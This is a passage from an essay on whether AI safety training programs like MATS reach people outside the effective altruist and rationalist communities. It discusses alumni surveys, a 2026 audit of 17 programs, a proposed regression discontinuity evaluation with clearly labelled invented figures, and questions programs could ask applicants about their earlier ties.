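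There is little data on how common such careers are. MATS's 2025 survey recorded whether alumni worked in government or academia, but the cohort table covers only safety organisations and frontier labs. Clay estimated that about 80% of the fellows in his dataset still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits, but he produced these figures quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted. He separately estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside their safety teams.

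If Clay is roughly right, perhaps one fellow in five no longer works in AI safety. Some presumably took ordinary jobs in software or finance. Programs would count them as failures, but a software engineer who spent three months at MATS and now works for an insurer might explain AI risks to colleagues who would never have applied to BlueDot. LinkedIn data are likely to miss many such people, because someone who has left the field has less reason to list a safety fellowship on their profile. Clay found 218 alumni of MATS, which had 446 at about that time.

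### Do outsiders become insiders?

Alumni have practical reasons to form ties with the older networks, whatever they think of the ideas. BlueDot Impact writes that for operations and program management jobs, "referrals and ecosystem fluency do most of the work", which leaves people outside the community without a clear route in. One speaker on its careers panel did join Apollo Research from outside, after working for a consultancy, an online retailer and the Singapore civil service, but for most people it is probably easier to socialise with the community.

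Some MATS alumni describe this kind of change. One felt "much more 'in the alignment world'" than they would have without the program. They knew more people and opportunities, and expected these ties to make them work harder and base big life decisions on AI safety. Another said the greatest benefit was a better picture of the field, which came from seminars, other fellows and conversations at parties. Neither mentions effective altruism. That might not matter much on Ahmed's account, because she and her colleagues are concerned with shared ways of thinking as well as membership, and people can take on a community's assumptions without using its name.

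Some of the most enthusiastic alumni were already close to the rationalist community. One, an insider before arriving, called MATS the most significant event of their life "besides reading the sequences", the essays by Yudkowsky that became the community's founding texts. MATS doesn't report how its alumni's ties changed, so we can't tell how many were already insiders and how many were new.

If AI safety training often led people into effective altruism, surveys of effective altruists might show it. In a 2024 survey of the EA community, respondents most often said they had first heard of the movement from a personal contact (18%) or 80,000 Hours (16%), and about 8% named a local or university EA group. No AI safety program is listed in the results. Respondents could choose "educational course", but more than three-quarters of those who did and gave details meant a university course or an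 online course by the philosopher Peter Singer.

AI safety courses therefore seem to introduce very few people to effective altruism, but they could still draw in people who had already heard of it. For example, a BlueDot graduate who heard of EA on a podcast might start going to meetings two years later with friends from the course. The survey would count that person as having first heard of EA through a podcast. Asked what had helped them get involved, 45% of respondents mentioned personal contact with effective altruists, which could include friends made at MATS or ARENA. The survey also can't count people who joined the AI safety or rationalist communities but don't consider themselves effective altruists, since they would have little reason to fill it in.

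More people probably move in the other direction, from EA to AI safety. In an earlier round of the same survey, about 60% of longtermists said they had previously prioritized a different cause, so many people seem to have joined EA for other reasons and come to AI later. 80,000 Hours also sends people to both EA and AI safety courses. It introduced about a quarter of the newest EA members in the survey to EA, and it referred 15% of the people BlueDot accepted for its alignment course in 2024. Someone who finds both through 80,000 Hours may therefore have ties to EA and AI safety even though neither led them to the other.

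Not all alumni come to feel part of the community. One MATS alumnus said the program had made them feel they "didn't have my place" in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether that was a useful thing to learn, and their interest in the field had slowed as a result. The admirer of the Sequences rated MATS as extraordinarily positive in every way except socially, so even years of familiarity with the community's ideas didn't guarantee feeling at home in it. People who felt out of place are probably among the least likely to answer alumni surveys, so if outsiders feel this way more often than insiders, the surveys will overstate how well the programs keep newcomers.

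## What would show that a program brought someone in

A training program can have a high placement rate but change few people's careers. Suppose a program admits 100 people who have already decided to enter AI safety, and 80 of them work in the field eighteen months later. If 76 of them would have entered the field anyway, the program added four people. Suppose a second program admits 100 undecided people and places 30, of whom five would have entered the field anyway. It added 25 people despite its much lower placement rate.

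To tell these programs apart, we need to know what would have happened to the same people without the program. Nobody can observe this directly, because each applicant either gets in or doesn't. BlueDot instead looked at what people in its 2022 course had planned beforehand, and found that 85 of the 105 who newly entered the field had already wanted to. Comparing participants with similar people who didn't take part is a stronger method.

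### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety posted an audit of 17 talent programs to the EA Forum. The auditor had no stake in any of them, used AI to search for the programs' claims about their results, then checked every figure against the live page.

None of the 17 had published a comparison group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two described the weaknesses of their method next to the headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Some of the most impressive numbers appeared only in promotional material. LASR Labs, a research program in London, said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but it had never published an impact report.

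The auditor was sympathetic about the reasons. Most of these programs are small and busy, and the people who run them have no training in evaluation. But the programs have received at least $70 million by the auditor's count, and they already have most of what a comparison requires, since they score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details.

An audit of published evidence can't show what programs and funders know privately. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without sharing the results. He also thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned its outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programs had little reason to do the same. He may be right, and that would be a reason for funders to ask for public evaluations.

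### What alumni say would have happened

Without a comparison group, programs mostly rely on participants' own guesses. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. "Probably" is a much stronger claim than "possibly", and MATS doesn't say how many people chose each. Ten percent said MATS had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months, though these groups can overlap with the 78%.

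The auditor was more struck that 30 percent of the surveyed alumni, about 22 people, said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. People that motivated are likely to get into alignment research somehow, so a program that selects them may get credit for careers they would have had anyway.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the 30% figure is weak evidence for it. Someone might be willing to work unpaid because they were entering the field anyway, or because MATS offered a mentor they couldn't find elsewhere. In the second case, the program could have made a large difference. The other 70% wanted at least some money, which suggests the stipend helped some of them take part.

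Individual alumni describe both kinds of effect. One told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the program. The founder of Timaeus, another organisation, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. A third person said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all, and wasn't sure it had been a good thing that they did. Alumni know their own plans better than any evaluator does, but they can't know what job offers or chance meetings they would have had if they hadn't been in Berkeley.

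### Just above and just below the cutoff

The auditor instead proposes a regression discontinuity study, which researchers can use when a score decides who receives something. It compares people "slightly above" the cutoff with people "slightly below" it, as *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) puts it. An applicant who scored 70 and got in is probably much like one who scored 69 and didn't. If their careers then differ, admission is the likely reason.

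The study would work as follows:

1. Define success before looking at any results. The auditor suggests full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Take the application scores from a past round and find the cutoff.
3. Look up everyone near the cutoff, admitted or rejected, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings.
4. Fit one line to the outcomes of people below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measure the gap where the lines meet the cutoff.

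The study estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people whose score X equals the cutoff c, where Y(1) is a person's outcome if admitted and Y(0) is their outcome if rejected. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains that we see only Y(1) above the cutoff and only Y(0) below it, so we have to extrapolate from each side to c.

Suppose a program scores 1,000 applicants on a 100-point scale and admits the 100 who score at least 70. Eighteen months later, 80 of those 100 work in AI safety, so the program advertises an 80% placement rate. Of the 40 admitted applicants who scored 70 to 72, 24 (60%) work in the field, compared with 18 (45%) of the 40 rejected applicants who scored 67 to 69.

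The gap is 15 percentage points, but part of it may exist because the admitted group scored about three points higher on average. If each extra point raises the chance of working in AI safety by one percentage point on both sides of the cutoff, the scores account for three of the 15 percentage points and the program accounts for the other 12. For every 100 people like those near the cutoff, the program would bring about 12 into the field who would not otherwise be there at that time, which is far fewer than 80.

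The comparison depends on luck largely determining the order of applicants near the cutoff. The auditor cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often shifted by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two people who turned out strongest was initially rated below average.

### Too few people near the line

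Forty people on each side is too few. Even without adjusting for scores, the 95% confidence interval for that 15-point gap runs from about −7 to +37 points, so the program might have had no effect or a very large one. A simple comparison would need about 170 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point difference, and an analysis that fits lines to the scores would need more.

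*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) follows young scientists who applied for grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1990 and 2005, including 561 who narrowly won and 623 who narrowly missed. The two groups were alike on all 11 characteristics examined. ARENA takes about 30 people a round, so it would need many years to reach such numbers. The auditor therefore suggests pooling several programs, though a pooled result couldn't show which of them worked.

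Many programs also don't have a clean cutoff. In summer 2026, MATS used its central score only to decide which applicants the streams would see, and 126 of those 804 applicants got an offer. If an offer raised someone's chance of an AI safety career by 15 percentage points, passing the central cutoff would raise it by only about two, and detecting that would take thousands of applicants on each side of the cutoff. MATS also let people past the cutoff by other routes, including 133 whom its language model had recommended for particular streams. The later stage has no obvious cutoff in the central score either, since streams ranked 2% of applicants in the fourth-lowest tenth of scores and 28% in the fifth-lowest.

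A simpler comparison might suit MATS better. An evaluator could compare the last people each stream took from its preference list with the next people on the list, who just missed out. The evaluator could start with the 63 people on the 2026 waiting list, removing or separately tracking any who later got in. This would be less rigorous than a true regression discontinuity, but much better than no comparison.

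The auditor says programs should also ask past applicants for consent or document a legal basis for using their data, because applicants gave their details to get a place, not to be studied. Programs should also replace names with codes and report no individual results. In future rounds, a consent box on the application form would solve most of the permission problem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many forms already let applicants agree to share their data with other employers.

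### Rejected applicants don't stand still

Even a large study would compare admission with rejection, not a world with the program to one without it, and rejection itself can change what people do. Wang and colleagues estimated that narrowly missing a grant led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system over the next ten years. Yet those who stayed did better than the narrow winners, with 16.1% of their papers in the first five years among the most cited in their field, against 13.3% for the winners. A near-miss study of MATS will therefore overstate the program's usefulness if rejection discourages people who would otherwise have kept trying, and understate it if rejection makes them try harder.

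Rejected applicants may also get in later. Of the 189 people whom MATS streams ranked in summer 2026, 86 had applied before. An evaluator who follows an earlier round should keep anyone rejected in that round in the rejected group, even if they got in later, and say that the study measures the effect of admission in that round rather than of ever getting in.

Other rejected applicants will join a different program. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied finalists for awards from the UK's Medical Research Council. It excluded 45 unsuccessful finalists who had won an early-career award elsewhere, which left 814 people. That makes sense for measuring the effect of an award compared with having none. But if an evaluator of MATS excluded rejected applicants who had joined another fellowship, the comparison would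 lose many of the most successful ones, and MATS would look better than it should.

Their results also show how much the choice of outcome matters. Stavropoulou and Viney found that award winners later raised more research money than unsuccessful finalists, but overall published no more and had no more citations. The study weighted applicants so that the two groups matched on age, earlier funding, publications and similar characteristics, rather than using a cutoff. Smaller AI safety programs could do this too, although weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how much someone cares about AI risk.

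### The people near the cutoff may matter least

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good accepted that its 15th-best applicant was about as good as its 16th, but said it ran its bootcamps mostly for the best three, who often achieved more than the other 12 combined. A study of people near the cutoff would leave those three out. The formal guides agree that the result of such a study applies only at the cutoff unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

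The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a program may change their careers less. This is plausible for getting a first job, but less convincing for founding an organization like Apollo Research, where the right people meeting a year earlier could matter a great deal. A funder could use a near-miss study to judge whether MATS should take 130 fellows instead of 120, but not to settle whether MATS should exist.

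### MATS's reply

Kidd mainly answered that MATS tries to move talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and doesn't need every one of them to owe their career to it. It picks the strongest applicants and assumes that anyone with a better option, such as a job at the UK AI Security Institute, would take that instead. If that assumption is right, as it probably is, MATS was each fellow's best option, but this doesn't show how much better it was than the next one.

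An evaluation can also measure how soon people enter the field. If an admitted applicant and a rejected one both work in AI safety after eighteen months, the auditor's main outcome would show no difference, even if the admitted applicant had started a year earlier. Recording the date of each person's first AI safety job would capture this, and the auditor agreed that this measure fits MATS's aim well.

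Most of Kidd's other objections were to a more demanding proposal, from a commenter with a background in global health, that MATS choose one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd said mentors are volunteers and MATS's main "client", and that MATS can't make them take fellows they don't want. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thought even a slightly weaker cohort could be a real loss. He also said the most important results take six to eighteen months to appear.

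These objections to a lottery are serious, but they are much weaker against a study of past rounds. The auditor pointed out that a retrospective design wouldn't change any mentor's choice or make any cohort worse. Some cohorts have already passed the eighteen-month mark, since summer 2024 was more than two years ago. The older rounds predate central review, so they would need the stream-by-stream comparison. The 2026 applicants won't reach eighteen months until late 2027.

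A retrospective study is also easier to manipulate. A program could try several definitions of success and publish only the one that made it look best, or publish nothing if none made it look good. The auditor can guard against this by publicly posting the definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and by having someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted judge the outcomes.

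### Would somebody else have taken the job?

Even a perfect comparison of applicants would show only how a program changed their careers, not who would otherwise have filled their jobs. Suppose an ARENA graduate gets a job that she would not have got without ARENA. If the employer's second choice would have done the job about as well, the field has gained little from her appointment.

The auditor found no program that had published anything on this, and suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The answer probably varies by job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026, but describes a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. An extra junior researcher may therefore take a job that someone else would have filled,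 while an experienced manager from outside the field may fill one that would have stayed empty.

### An effect on careers is not outside reach

None of this shows whether a program reaches outsiders. A program could do very well in a near-miss study by moving a third of its participants from software jobs into safety research, even if all of them had read LessWrong for years. Another could admit only people with no ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community and change none of their careers. Marta, the invented physicist, might count as a great success in a near-miss study because MATS moved her out of particle physics, though she first heard of the program on LessWrong.

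To measure reach, a program would need to ask every applicant about earlier ties:

- Where and when did you first come across AI safety?
- How did you hear of this program?
- Before that, had you taken part in effective altruist, rationalist or AI safety groups or events, or regularly read their forums, and for roughly how many hours?
- Do you consider yourself an effective altruist or a rationalist?

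The first two questions can have different answers. In *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*, an Indian project manager living in Germany describes attending the bootcamp with no machine-learning background. Going by occupation, this person looks like a clear success for outside recruitment. But they first came across AI governance as a possible career in an 80,000 Hours book, and later found the bootcamp on the organization's job board. They may still never have met an effective altruist, so the third question matters too.

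Answers to the first question would also identify people another program had brought in, such as a nurse who found BlueDot through a search engine before applying to SPAR.

MATS asked applicants how long they had been involved in AI safety and had them answer in free text. Multiple-choice answers would be easier to use.

Programs should then report the answers for applicants, admitted participants and alumni, using the same definitions throughout and saying how many people didn't answer. The table shows why one figure isn't enough. Its numbers are invented, though the stages resemble those at MATS. "Outsider" here means someone who reported no earlier involvement on the third question.

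| Stage | People | Outsiders | Outsider share | Outsiders who got through from the stage before | Others who got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | — | — |
| Reached mentor review | 800 | 320 | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| Ranked by a mentor | 200 | 60 | 30% | 19% | 29% |
| Joined the program | 120 | 30 | 25% | 50% | 64% |
| In AI safety after eighteen months | 90 | 18 | 20% | 60% | 80% |

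Half of this program's applicants came from outside the older networks, but four-fifths of the alumni who stayed in the field came from inside them, so the program and its critics could each cite an accurate figure. No single stage looks very unfair, but together the small differences made applicants from outside only a quarter as likely as those from inside to end up working in AI safety.

A falling share of outsiders wouldn't by itself show that selectors favour insiders, so programs should also compare applicants with similar skill scores. But it would show which stage of selection to examine. If most of the fall came before mentor review, the program could change its own scoring, but if most came afterwards, the program would have to talk to its mentors.

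For alumni, programs should use their application answers, since memories change and people who have left the field often ignore surveys. Programs could ask again after eighteen months about ties to effective altruism and the rationalist community, to see who had since joined. A program as small as ARENA should combine results from several rounds before publishing, or readers might be able to identify the outsiders.

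Combining data on reach with a comparison group would show how many outsiders a program brought into the field, which neither would show alone. Suppose that among similar applicants whom the invented program rejected, 20% of the outsiders and 70% of the others are working in AI safety after eighteen months. If the people it admitted would have entered the field at the same rates without it, six of the 30 outsiders and 63 of the other 90 would be working in AI safety anyway. The program therefore added 12 outsiders and nine others. Outsiders were a quarter of its participants and had a lower placement rate, but they made up more than half of the people it brought in.

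Such a result would be reliable only with far larger numbers than these, and the true pattern could be the reverse. ML4Good may be the first to gather some of the data. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published an impact assessment with a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it aimed to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants. If it also asked everyone in both groups about their earlier ties, it could start to measure both its reach and its effect.
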